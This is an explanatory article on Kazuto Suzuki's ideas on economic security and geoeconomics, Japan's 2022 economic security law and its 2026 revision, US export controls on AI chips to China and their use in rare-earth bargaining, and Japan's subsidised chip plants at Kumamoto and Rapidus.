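# Kazuto Suzuki on economic security, chip export controls and the US–China technology contest

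## Who is Kazuto Suzuki, and what does he mean by economic security?

Kazuto Suzuki is a Japanese scholar of international politics who studies how governments use trade, technology and supply chains to put pressure on one another. He is professor of science and technology policy at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Public Policy and director of the Institute of Geoeconomics, a think tank in Tokyo. In Japan his subject is called economic security, which means protecting a country from political pressure that others apply by economic means. In the standard example, from 2010, Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near the Senkaku islands, which both countries claim. China then held back exports of rare earths, 17 minerals used in smartphones, electric cars and weapons. Much of the same argument now concerns the advanced chips that large AI models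 run on.

Suzuki took his doctorate at the Sussex European Institute in England, and one of his books is about space programmes and international politics. From 2013 to July 2015 he served on the panel of experts for the UN Security Council's sanctions committee on Iran. He has also been president of the Japan Association of International Security and Trade, according to the biography printed with his essay *The shift from economic security to geoeconomics* (2024). He has therefore worked with some of the policy tools he writes about. He addresses much of his writing to the officials and executives who have to carry out Japan's policy. He is close to that policy and mostly wants it to succeed, though he also criticises it.

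### Why autonomy is not enough

In *ルールに基づく国際秩序の動揺と地経学の台頭* (2024), an essay on the rise of geoeconomics, Suzuki recounts that for decades after the Second World War, Western governments treated trade as "low politics", secondary to diplomacy and defence. Trade blocs and sanctions had helped to bring on the war, so governments built the new order on free trade and assumed that tariff disputes would stay confined to trade. Even when relations between Tokyo and Beijing soured in the 2010s, economic ties continued, a pattern the Japanese called "cold politics, hot economics".

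Companies moved production to wherever it was cheapest, and for some goods a single country ended up with most of the supply. That country could then use its supply as a threat. Suzuki dates this change to the rare earths episode and follows it through China's trade restrictions on Norway, Lithuania and Australia. He also includes Donald Trump's tariffs on China and the Biden administration's controls on chip exports, which it tightened sharply in October 2022. These are all examples of economic statecraft, the use of economic tools to reach foreign policy goals. He thinks the separation of politics from economics ended once such statecraft became normal.

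His basic remedy is strategic autonomy, which means not depending so heavily on any one country that it can apply pressure by cutting supply. In *De la seguridad económica a la geoeconomía*, a November 2025 article for the yearbook of the Barcelona think tank CIDOB, he describes ways to achieve this. A government can build up stocks, which helps for a while. It can promote recycling, though that is expensive and he is unsure how much it achieves. Companies can also buy from more countries, but they then pay more than they need to in every year without a supply disruption.

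Rare earths show how hard that is to sustain. Suzuki writes that dependence on China has fallen from over 90% to about 60%. For Japan alone, the economist Shiro Armstrong (2024) reports in *Economic Security in Japan* that China's share of supply fell from over 95% to around 50% by 2012, then climbed back above 70% because the Chinese product was cheap.

Autonomy also does not deter other countries from applying pressure, Suzuki argued in *経済安全保障における重要技術の課題* (2022), an article for the magazine of Keidanren, Japan's big-business federation. A country with stockpiles and many suppliers suffers less when another country cuts it off, but the country applying the pressure still risks little. For deterrence, Japan needs strategic indispensability, which means making things others cannot replace, so that they fear retaliation if they apply pressure. One of his examples is carbon fibre, which several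 countries produce, but he says only the Japanese product is strong enough for aircraft.

Suzuki's policy is less hawkish than his vocabulary. He argues that Japan should develop technologies China lacks, guard the know-how closely, and actively sell China the products so that China comes to rely on them. If Japan stopped trading for fear of leaks, China would have more reason to develop the technology itself, and Japan would lose its leverage. Suzuki told Keidanren's readers that economic security takes more than distancing Japan from China out of emotion.

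Leverage also works badly for a country that is itself vulnerable. In 1973, Arab oil producers restricted exports to countries that supported Israel, but they could not keep it up because they depended so heavily on others for everything except oil. For this reason, Suzuki holds that indispensability cannot replace autonomy and that a country needs some of both.

Both terms come from a December 2020 proposal by a group within the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, not from Suzuki. He examined the proposal in *現代的経済安全保障の論点* (2021), an article for the foreign policy journal *Gaiko*. He enthusiastically adopted the idea of indispensability but complained that nobody had said how much risk to remove, or at what price. A definition without those limits would let a government subsidise domestic factories indefinitely.

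Suzuki used face masks as an example. During the shortage of early 2020, people called masks a strategic good and wanted Japanese factories to make them. Then supply recovered, and masks sold for a few yen at most, too little for any Japanese manufacturer to survive. A government that still wants a secure supply has to cover the difference between price and cost every year, hold large stocks, or get companies to spread production over several countries. Suzuki argued that in each case somebody should first work out whether the protection is worth the money.

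In 2021 he defined economic security very broadly, as using economic means to protect citizens' lives and property and the values of the state. By the Keidanren article he had narrowed it to the ability to cope with economic pressure from other countries, and he has broadly kept to that. He also worried about overly broad concepts in government documents. In one bullet of his January 2023 slides on Japan's new National Security Strategy, *国家安全保障戦略における経済安全保障*, he warned, without elaborating, that an all-inclusive concept of security risks "securitization", or turning ordinary questions into security questions. He was more explicit about indispensability, which he thinks may deter other countries but does not prevent military confrontation.

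### The Japanese concept and the American one

Suzuki's fullest summary of the concept as Japan practises it is *経済安全保障から地経学へ* (2024), the Japanese original of his essay on the shift to geoeconomics. He lists five features:

1. The separation of politics and economics has ended and coercion is more common, so Japan puts the weight on strategic autonomy.
2. Japan's measures are defensive. The American concept includes measures that go on the attack.
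3. Security costs money that a company minding its profits would not spend. How much cost to bear is a political decision, and the government talks it through with business.
4. Restrictions often clash with free trade rules, so the government should keep them as few as it can. The slogan for this, "small yard, high fence", is in English even in the Japanese text.
5. Japan also seeks strategic indispensability, to make coercion harder.

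In a brief for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Suzuki explains another contrast with the United States. People discussing economic security in Japan assume an adversary, a government that deliberately stops an export or plants malicious software in key infrastructure. American discussions of supply chains include natural disasters and pandemic lockdowns as well, since the aim is to keep goods arriving whatever the cause of a disruption. Americans also use "economic security" to mean job security and food security, often with a protectionist slant. Japanese and American officials can therefore agree that economic security is important but have different problems in mind.

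The distinction is useful, though Japanese law does not fully follow it. The Cabinet Office's summary *経済安全保障推進法等の改正概要* (2026) lists dependence on outside supply and the likelihood of an interruption among the criteria for supporting a product. A product that depends on outside supply could meet both criteria whether the risk is an earthquake abroad or an embargo.

### The 2022 Act and its revision

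Parliament passed the law, the Economic Security Promotion Act, in May 2022. Armstrong describes its four parts. The best-funded part concerns the supply of key products. The government designates goods, at first 11 of them, including semiconductors, batteries and permanent magnets, and companies that submit plans to diversify or stockpile can get financial help. Another part requires operators of essential infrastructure, in fields such as electricity, railways, telecommunications and banking, to submit to screening before they install key equipment or outsource its maintenance. The remaining two parts support research in advanced technologies and let the government keep sensitive patent applications secret.

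The government named 20 fields for the research part, including AI. Suzuki objected in 2022 that most of them matched a list the United States had already drawn up. He could not tell whether Japan was trying to become indispensable or only to avoid falling behind.

The parts also differ in how much they require of companies. Suzuki pointed out in an interview with World Geostrategic Insights, an online publication, that support for supply chains is voluntary. An infrastructure operator, however, cannot buy a system from a hostile country even if that system is cheaper or better.

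The Act was due for review after three years. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered the work to start on 7 November 2025, and parliament enacted the revised law on 10 June 2026, as the Cabinet Secretariat's timeline *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について* records. In the interview Suzuki picked out five aims:

- support for Japanese companies' projects overseas
- better protection of data, genomic data included
- help for services such as laying undersea cables, where the old law covered only goods
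- the addition of health care to the list of critical infrastructure
- a think tank for economic security

The state will take on part of the risk of the overseas projects. Jiji Press' *Japan to Support Economic Security Biz Projects Abroad* (2026) gives refuelling bases as an example. The Japan Bank for International Cooperation will make subordinated investments, which absorb losses before private investors' money does.

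The enacted plan puts the think tank in the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), not under the National Security Secretariat, where Suzuki placed it. However, the government's expert council had understood that the secretariat, which coordinates security policy for the cabinet, would direct the think tank's work.

Suzuki described these changes without much criticism. Council members asked harder questions at their meeting on 16 January 2026, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's summary, *「経済安全保障法制に関する有識者会議」（第14回）議事要旨* (2026). Suzuki was not among the 14 members present. One member asked whether three years of measures had made Japan more secure, and thought the council needed an answer before making its final recommendations. Another, unhappy that the government planned two think tanks, warned that critics would accuse officials of growing fat on economic security.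 The officials agreed that a review of results was necessary. They reported 135 approved supply plans, only six of them for critical minerals, where projects often depend on mines abroad and take longer to arrange. The number of plans is some evidence of activity but little evidence of whether another government would now hesitate to cut Japan off, and it does not settle the question of costs and benefits that Suzuki had raised in 2021.

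The revision passed parliament with most of the opposition in favour. The Communist Party voted against it, and its newspaper, しんぶん赤旗, objected in *経済安保法改定が成立* (2026) that Japan was following an American strategy of containing China. The article also reported a Communist legislator's fear that the state would monitor researchers connected with the think tank.

### From economic security to geoeconomics

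By then Suzuki had already begun to think the term "economic security" too narrow. His 2024 essay describes large subsidies for chip factories, including one for the start-up Rapidus, and a programme that supplies security assistance to friendly countries. These policies fit badly with a purely defensive concept. He calls the whole field geoeconomics, meaning the use of economic resources and dependence as instruments of state power, for attack as well as defence. Economic security is the defensive half, while industrial policy and aid can serve the offensive half when a government uses them to influence others.

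On this view, power depends partly on who relies on whom. The CIDOB article applies this idea to Russia and Taiwan but does not quantify it. After Russia invaded Ukraine, many countries stayed out of the Western sanctions because they needed Russian energy and grain, and Suzuki counts that as Russian power. Taiwan has few natural resources, but in mid-2025 its chipmaker TSMC was the only company able to mass-produce the most advanced logic chips. If China took the island by force, it would risk losing its own access to those chips, which is why people speak of a "silicon shield".

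The United States and China have far more of this power than anyone else. Japan cannot match them, so Suzuki concludes that it should defend international rules that restrain coercion. His favourite precedent is the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that Japan and the other remaining members rescued after Trump abandoned it.

The wider term more accurately describes what governments do, since a subsidy for a would-be world leader in chips is hard to call strictly defensive. But it gives up the limits that made the Japanese concept distinctive. If any industry that might give Japan influence abroad counts as an instrument of power, it is difficult to say which industries do not, and Suzuki's warning about securitization applies to his own framework. The vocabulary may still be changing. On 4 December 2026 his institute published a bulletin by Paul Nadeau, a visiting fellow there,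 titled *The Era of Economic Security Is Over*.

### Open markets as security

Armstrong, who works at the Australian National University and at RIETI, the future home of the government's think tank, instead sees openness as a source of security. Japan grows 38% of its food and produces 12% of its energy. It has met the rest of its needs by buying from the cheapest seller in an open world market, under rules that others also followed. Armstrong sees the new measures as insurance policies whose premiums may rise.

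Armstrong's best evidence is Australia. In 2020 China restricted Australian exports worth A$17 billion, about 12% of what Australia sold to China, to punish it politically. The attempt failed because exporters found other buyers and the World Trade Organization (WTO) offered a way out of the dispute. The same restrictions would have hurt much more in a world of closing markets, which economic security measures could help to bring about if every country adopted them. Armstrong even has doubts about the founding case of 2010, because China was already restricting rare earth exports before the collision at sea.

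Suzuki would accept much of this. He too says that Japan cannot do without the free trade system and cannot ignore the rules as the United States and China do. He is less confident that markets will stay open when Japan needs them. That worry is reasonable, since the WTO's appeals system has been out of action since 2019. The Australian case is less reassuring than it looks, because Australia and China had both joined a substitute arrangement for appeals that does not bind the United States.

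Suzuki and Armstrong disagree most about what happens when a country uses its indispensability. In 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, Japan tightened export controls on three materials that Korean chip and screen makers needed. Suzuki cites this as showing Japanese indispensability in practice, though he asks whether a government should use an advantage that companies earned. The episode also fits poorly with his claim that Japan's approach is strictly defensive. Armstrong concludes that the measures largely backfired. Some of the Japanese suppliers moved production to South Korea and elsewhere to keep their customers, and the Korean government began looking for other sources.

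## How does he explain the US chip controls on China, and have events borne him out?

The United States has used export controls on a far larger scale than Japan did against South Korea in 2019. On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began to require licences, which it would usually refuse, for four kinds of help to China's computing industry:

- **Chips.** Exporters needed a licence to send China processors above certain limits on computing speed and on how fast chips exchange data. The limits caught Nvidia's A100 and H100, which companies used to train large AI models.
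- **Supercomputers.** Suppliers needed a licence for parts bound for the most powerful Chinese machines.
- **Equipment.** The same applied to tools for Chinese factories that make logic chips of the 14 or 16-nanometre generation or better (smaller numbers mean newer generations), or the densest memory chips.
- **People.** American citizens and residents could no longer support such factories without permission.

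The rules also reached many foreign chips that manufacturers produce with American tools or software, so a Taiwanese factory could not simply step in.

Suzuki thought people would remember the date of the US chip controls on China as they remember 11 September 2001. He explained why in *Why the semiconductor competition between the U.S. and China is significant*, a January 2023 essay for his institute.

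### Why chips are different

Soon after taking office, President Biden ordered a review of four American supply chains: semiconductors, large batteries, pharmaceuticals and critical minerals. Suzuki points out that the United States depends on China for all of these except semiconductors. By his figures, China makes a third of the world's storage batteries and holds 70% of the market for battery materials such as lithium and about 80% of the market for rare earths. He gives no figure for the active ingredients in medicines, but says American dependence is great. His figure for battery production looks low, since the International Energy Agency put China's share of lithium-ion production at three-quarters in 2022, but a higher figure strengthens his contrast with semiconductors.

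Suzuki writes that the United States does not rely on China at all for chips. Taiwan and South Korea are strong in making advanced chips, the United States is strong in designing them, and Japanese, American and Dutch companies dominate chipmaking equipment. China trails in all three areas. It buys its best chips from Taiwan, and its own chip industry needs Western design data and machines. The controls therefore cannot have been meant to reduce American dependence on China.

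Suzuki concludes that Washington wants to widen the gap with China by holding back its chip industry while developing better chips with American allies. The purpose is ultimately military. AI, supercomputers and quantum technology all need advanced chips, and American policymakers believe that a lead in AI and quantum technology translates directly into military superiority. Suzuki notes that the controls did not cover ordinary chips, which fits this explanation.

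Good evidence supports his reading. Three weeks before the controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Until then, Sullivan said, the policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead.

The claim about dependence is weaker for the older "legacy" chips used in cars and appliances. By 2024 Suzuki himself feared that China, which can make these chips more cheaply than anyone else, would take over the market and ruin producers such as Japan's Renesas. Controls that keep Chinese factories from making the most advanced chips may even encourage them to make more legacy chips.

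### The Thucydides trap

Suzuki explains why Washington would go so far by using the "Thucydides trap", the political scientist Graham Allison's term for the danger of conflict when a rising power challenges a dominant one. Allison was mainly concerned with war, and found that 12 of 16 such rivalries over 500 years had led to it. Suzuki applies the idea to economics, arguing that a dominant power is more vulnerable when it depends on its challenger, so it tries to end that dependence and keep any lead it has. He thinks the United States is prepared to distort the free trade order it had upheld since the Second World War to do this.

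The comparison explains the motive better than it predicts the policy. If the rivalry alone drove the controls, we would expect them to tighten under any president, but the United States loosened some of them in 2025. Suzuki also does not extend the comparison to war. When an interviewer told him in 2024 that Chinese scholars saw the sanctions on Russia as a prelude to what China might face, he answered that the chip controls were simply an attempt to maintain technological superiority. He thought real sanctions on China were "unthinkable" unless it invaded Taiwan, because of the cost to the United States and to Japan, whose largest trading partner was still China.

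### Getting allies to join

American controls on equipment would have achieved much less if Chinese factories could have bought Japanese and Dutch machines instead. In his 2023 essay, Suzuki describes how Washington tested both countries' determination as allies by pressing them to choose between their economic interests and American strategic objectives. At the end of January 2023, both agreed to restrict their exports. That July, Japan began to require licences for 23 more types of chipmaking equipment.

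Suzuki described the pressure differently in the 2024 interview with the podcast ChinaTalk, which Ebrahimi (2024) excerpted in *Japanese Chip Policy in an "Economic National Security" Era*. Companies such as Tokyo Electron stood to lose billions of dollars in sales. American pressure gave the Japanese government "a good excuse" to accept the limits and made the limits easier to explain to shareholders. He thinks Japan hides behind the United States too much when it confronts China.

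The request was also legally new for Japan, which had built its export controls on international agreements, above all the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Suzuki says the chip rules were the first time Japan had restricted exports that no such group had agreed to restrict. He considers Wassenaar obsolete because it needs unanimity and Russia is a member. He expects future controls to be "minilateral", meaning agreed among a few like-minded countries. He sees the arrangement between Japan, the United States and the Netherlands as a start but "not very convincing", and would like 10 to 15 countries to take part.

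Each additional member would have its own sales to protect. South Korea and Taiwan had lobbied for their chipmakers' factories in China to be exempt from the American rules. Suzuki plays this down because they only wanted to keep existing capacity there, which will sooner or later be obsolete. He is harsher about Japan's own controls on South Korea in 2019. He calls them a diplomatic failure that only caused more anger, which is close to Armstrong's verdict.

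Suzuki once helped monitor UN sanctions on Iran, but in these remarks he focuses more on how sanctions hurt the countries that impose them than on how smugglers evade them. He told ChinaTalk that sanctions "always run two ways", so a government needs a national consensus that the pain is worth it. In a talk at the World Policy Conference, Suzuki (2024) gave the example of Russia. Nearly three years into the war in Ukraine, Japan was still buying Russian liquefied natural gas, and other countries were still buying Russian oil and diamonds.

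By this reasoning the chip controls should be easier to sustain, because the allies lose some sales but no essential imports. But the Russian purchases were open and often legal, while Chinese users can get access to advanced chips in less visible ways. A dealer can send the chips through a third country, or a data centre there can rent out their computing power.

### Rare earths for chips

In the same talk, a month after Donald Trump's re-election, Suzuki predicted that politicians like Trump would use economic ties to threaten other countries, because no country wants to be left out. When Trump did this, Suzuki at first considered the policy "more political than strategic" and attributed much of it to a desire for quick wins before the 2026 midterm elections (*Is there a method behind the Trumponomics madness?*, April 2025).

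By September he had set out a more systematic account in *Trump's Tariff Policy through a Geoeconomic Perspective*, which divides a state's economic power into strategic autonomy and two kinds of indispensability, in goods and in markets. The United States takes about 13% of the world's imports, so most exporters cannot do without its market. Canada retaliated against Trump's tariffs but backed down when he raised them to 35%. Japan, the European Union and South Korea promised huge investments in return for lower tariffs.

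When Trump announced tariffs of 145%, China responded by restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals that American industry could not easily replace. Washington then softened its position and even let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay within American export limits. Suzuki concludes that only a country with such indispensable goods can withstand Trump's tariffs.

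In 2023 Suzuki treated rare earths and chips as separate cases, with China strong in rare earths and the United States in chips. Two years later China was using rare earths to loosen the US controls on chips. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in July 2025 that the H20 decision was part of the negotiations over rare earths, which supports Suzuki's account.

It also broke with Biden's policy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, observed in *London Calling* that Biden's officials had often presented export controls as "off the table", something China would have to live with. Trump's use of seemingly temporary controls in bargaining was new. The concession was modest, though, because China only regained access to the H20, a weak chip that the United States had blocked that April.

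The H200 is a more serious case, since it is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. China announced much wider rare earth controls on 9 October 2025, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff the next day. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. On 8 December, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee, and the Commerce Department put this into a rule in January 2026, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra.

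In *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry* (2026), Eiki Tagami, a colleague of Suzuki's, describes this as an exchange in which the United States allowed the H200 with conditions and China suspended its stricter controls for a year. That is plausible but rests largely on the order of events. In a timeline by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the list of what each side gave at Busan does not mention chips. It shows that the United States dropped the 100% tariff and postponed a rule that would have extended its blacklist to companies' subsidiaries.

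The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, supported selling the H200 for reasons that did not depend on what China did with its minerals, and opposed only the fee. It argued in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that sales would take money from Chinese chipmakers, pay for American research and keep China's leading AI companies reliant on American technology.

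### Licences without deliveries

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

Licences were not the main obstacle. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The approvals covered about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that exporters had applied to sell, according to 東洋経済オンライン's *エヌビディア騒動で米議会が対中半導体輸出実績を公表､申請数340万個に対し許可数はわずか88万個弱* (2026). But the entries are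 marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes's *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

Chinese policy is part of the explanation. METI's timeline shows that China's internet regulator raised fears of a hidden "back door" in the H20 in July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that sales would resume. In August the Chinese authorities advised companies not to use Nvidia chips for government or national security work. CSIS, in *Export Controls*, attributes the lack of H200 shipments to restrictions by both governments. The Asia Society says in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade and Technology?* that Chinese technology companies still need some American chips to keep up in AI, while the government wants to replace them with domestic ones.

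Suzuki's 2024 talk helps explain this. He said no country was willing to deepen its dependence on others and create more vulnerabilities. China's government has watched Washington block a chip and allow it again three months later, so it has good reason not to make its AI industry depend on the next chip Washington offers.

### After the truce

The rare earth truce was due to end in November 2026. On 9 November China extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027, while the two governments negotiated a longer deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China also extended a separate suspension of restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

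The truce never covered all of China's controls. A table by the Japan External Trade Organization (JETRO) shows that China postponed its October 2025 measures, which applied to foreign products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths. It did not postpone its April 2025 controls on seven rare earths. China therefore kept much of its leverage, and because the extensions are short, the postponed measures could soon take effect.

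The United States still tightened its controls again. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the purpose was to stop companies from using third countries to get around existing restrictions.

The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. That is about 760 H200s by Nvidia's published specifications. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator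 cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips between them. Operators that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It formally repeals most of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide licensing that the Trump administration had declined to enforce after protests from industry and allies. Shortly afterwards, 東洋経済オンライン reported that the Commerce Department had placed export restrictions on companies linked to the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, including some with ties to Alibaba.

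A reader of Suzuki's 2025 essay would not fully expect this. China's leverage seems to have won it particular concessions without ending the American policy. If China's minerals had simply forced Washington to retreat, it would be surprising to see a major new restriction in the middle of negotiations, or to see China extend the second suspension days later. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards wider controls since October 2022, "in fits and starts", which is closer to what Suzuki wrote in 2023.

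### Do the controls slow China down?

Chinese factories have already passed the limit that the United States set in 2022, when its controls aimed to keep them from reaching even 14 or 16 nanometres. In September 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. But TechInsights had found a simpler 7-nanometre chip from SMIC in July 2022, before the controls existed, so the phone does not show that the controls spurred the breakthrough. SMIC also could not buy the Dutch machines that print the finest patterns, so it had to use older equipment, which takes more steps and usually wastes more chips. Apple released a phone with a 3-nanometre processor from TSMC in September 2023.

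The gap in computing power is still large. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less efficient. The estimate compares two sites, not the countries' total capacity, and Chinese companies have also rented computing power abroad. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), The Business Times reported, from unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

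Critics of the controls reply that they are pushing China to do without American technology. CSIS's *Export Controls* holds that they have led China to accelerate an unprecedented drive for self-sufficiency. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* adds that they may reduce American companies' revenue and therefore their research budgets. China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips well before 2022, so it is hard to say how much of the effort the controls caused. The two sides are also partly considering different periods. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, accepts that controls can delay China but denies that they can secure a lasting American lead, and argues that the United States should also invest more in its own innovation.

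Suzuki's own words come closest to Wessner's position. In *経済安全保障における「重要度」をどう見定めるか*, Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki (2026) warn that a country with a technological lead can eventually make its rivals technologically subordinate. In 2024 Suzuki still thought China depended heavily on Western technology and equipment, which implies that withholding them hurts China. But in 2022 he warned Japan that a halt in sales would push China to develop its own technology, and that warning should apply to American chips too.

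He prefers continued sales, a position close to ITIF's case for selling the H200. China's reluctance to buy suggests that this approach works poorly once the seller has shown it may cut off supply.

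## Why does he think Japan should make advanced chips again?

Japan joined the American export controls by restricting sales of its machines for making advanced chips. It makes hardly any of these chips itself, and its government is spending trillions of yen to change that. Suzuki (2025) explained why he supports the effort in *The Japanese Semiconductor Renaissance*, an essay for the US-based National Bureau of Asian Research. The Institute of Geoeconomics published a shorter version, *In chip renaissance, Japan is learning from past mistakes*. Both came out in March 2025.

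### How Japan lost its lead

Japanese companies' share of world chip sales fell from 50.3% in 1988 to 10.0% in 2019, according to *日本Rapidus獲政府2.3兆日圓力挺 挑戰2奈米晶片盼重振半導體榮光* (吳, 2026). Suzuki puts most of the blame for this fall on how Japanese companies organised the business. He thinks the 1986 chip trade agreement that the United States pressed on Japan, which people often blame, was only one trigger.

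Hitachi and Toshiba were huge electronics companies, and each had one division that did everything in chipmaking from design to packaging. Chipmakers have to keep paying for new factories, and even rich companies found it hard to keep investing so much in a single division.

Taiwan's TSMC, founded in 1987, was a foundry, a company that makes chips other companies have designed. It concentrated production for many customers in one place and spent the profits on better factories. It also improved its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. A wafer is a silicon disc that holds many chips, and processing it costs about the same however many of them work. A plant with an 80% yield therefore spends half as much per working chip as a plant with a 40% yield.

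The Japanese government tried to pool the industry's engineers in "all Japan" projects, but the companies were rivals and kept their best people for themselves. Suzuki writes that by the time they merged some of their chip businesses into Renesas, it was too late.

Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong agree with much of this in *Chips in Japan* (2025), but they give more weight to the 1986 agreement, which set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips and so allowed South Korean companies to undercut them. They also point to a trust problem that Suzuki leaves out. Some Japanese companies made chips for outside designers, but they wanted to know so much about the designs that customers feared the companies would copy them. TSMC's customers had less reason to fear this because its charter barred it from selling chips under its own name.

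Suzuki believes the new policy avoids the old mistakes. The government now subsidises any company that will produce in Japan, whatever its nationality, and the new plants are foundries that work with foreign partners. This description fits the TSMC plant in Kumamoto well, but it fits Rapidus, the start-up in Hokkaido, less well. Eight Japanese companies founded Rapidus and the state provides most of its funding, which looks rather like another "all Japan" project, although this time the technology comes from abroad.

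### Kumamoto

Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM) is a joint venture of TSMC, Sony, Denso and Toyota. It began mass production at the end of 2024, and the government agreed to cover about half of the construction costs. Suzuki thinks JASM serves Japan's strategic autonomy because it provides a steady domestic supply of the 28-nanometre chips used in cars and camera sensors. Its foreign ownership matters less because, as Negrine and colleagues report, the subsidies oblige JASM to keep producing in Japan for the long term and to serve Japanese customers first in a shortage.

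As examples of the danger, he cites a winter storm in Texas and a fire at a Renesas plant, which contributed to shortages that held up production of cars, water heaters and contactless cards. Neither was an act of coercion, though he defines economic security in terms of coercion. The Renesas plant was also in Japan, so domestic production was no protection. Chiang (2026) reported in August, in *Kumamoto semiconductor production recovers, TSMC's Japan subsidiary returns to normal operations*, that an earthquake had disrupted production that year at JASM, which is also in Japan.

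The risk of a Chinese attack on Taiwan is a better argument for the plant, but neither essay mentions it. Hiyama, in *Rapidus 'last opportunity' to put Japan back on global chip map*, cites this risk as a reason Japan and the United States want to rely less on TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

The plans for both of JASM's plants have changed since Suzuki wrote. The economy ministry approved the new plans on 16 October 2026, according to 中央社's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). The table compares them with Rapidus.

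| Plant | Process | Public money | Mass production |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASM, first plant | 22 to 28 nm | Up to ¥476 billion | Since the end of 2024 |
| JASM, second plant | 3 nm | Not yet set (¥732 billion under the old plan) | From December 2028 |
| Rapidus | 2 nm | About ¥2.6 trillion so far | Standard chips between October 2027 and March 2028, AI chips in the year to March 2029 or later |

The second plant was going to make 48,000 wafers a month, mostly at 6 to 12 nanometres. It will now start with 6,000 a month at 3 nanometres, because TSMC expects more demand from AI. Later growth depends on how much the government pays. TSMC has also dropped the 12 to 16-nanometre chips from the first plant. It now plans to make 51,000 wafers a month across the two plants, about half the earlier total.

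No company has made 3-nanometre chips in Japan before, so the change should reduce the country's dependence on Taiwan for AI hardware. But Suzuki's case for JASM was about ordinary chips. Japan will get fewer of those than it expected, because even with a subsidy, TSMC decides what to make in Kumamoto based on what its customers want.

### Rapidus

Rapidus, founded in 2022, is a much bigger gamble. Suzuki says Japan's own know-how stops at 40 nanometres, and Rapidus wants to go straight to 2. IBM developed the 2-nanometre process and has trained Rapidus's engineers, and the Belgian centre Imec helps with research.

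Rapidus has run its pilot line since April 2025. In November 2026, Shilov (2026) reported in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* that the company had working transistors but was struggling to build them into working memory cells of the kind processors need on the chip itself. According to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026), Rapidus had responded to questions about its progress by repeating that it would start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, and called the details of its research confidential.

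On 3 December Rapidus gave up part of that schedule, according to a report by the newspaper Nikkei, summarised in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026). Rapidus had planned two design kits, the technical instructions a customer needs to design a chip for a particular factory. The standard kit, for cars and robots, is still on course, but the more complex one, for AI data centres, is late.

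Rapidus blames the delay on rising demands from potential customers, as 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026) reports. That may well be true, but it is only part of the explanation. According to the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Nikkei also found that work on the memory cells was well behind and that TSMC had been making 2-nanometre chips for Apple in volume since the summer.

The delay affects the chips that Suzuki's argument depends on. He expects demand for AI chips to outgrow what TSMC and a few others can supply, so he concludes that a Japanese company able to make 2-nanometre chips would become essential to the world market.

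Rapidus also needs customers. A chip factory costs nearly as much to run half empty as full, so without large orders each chip is too expensive. But customers have good reasons to wait. They have to design a chip for one foundry's process, and moving it to another means redoing much of the work. One executive said in *Japan’s $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (Okasaka and Nussey, 2026) that a company that left TSMC for Rapidus could not go back if things went wrong.

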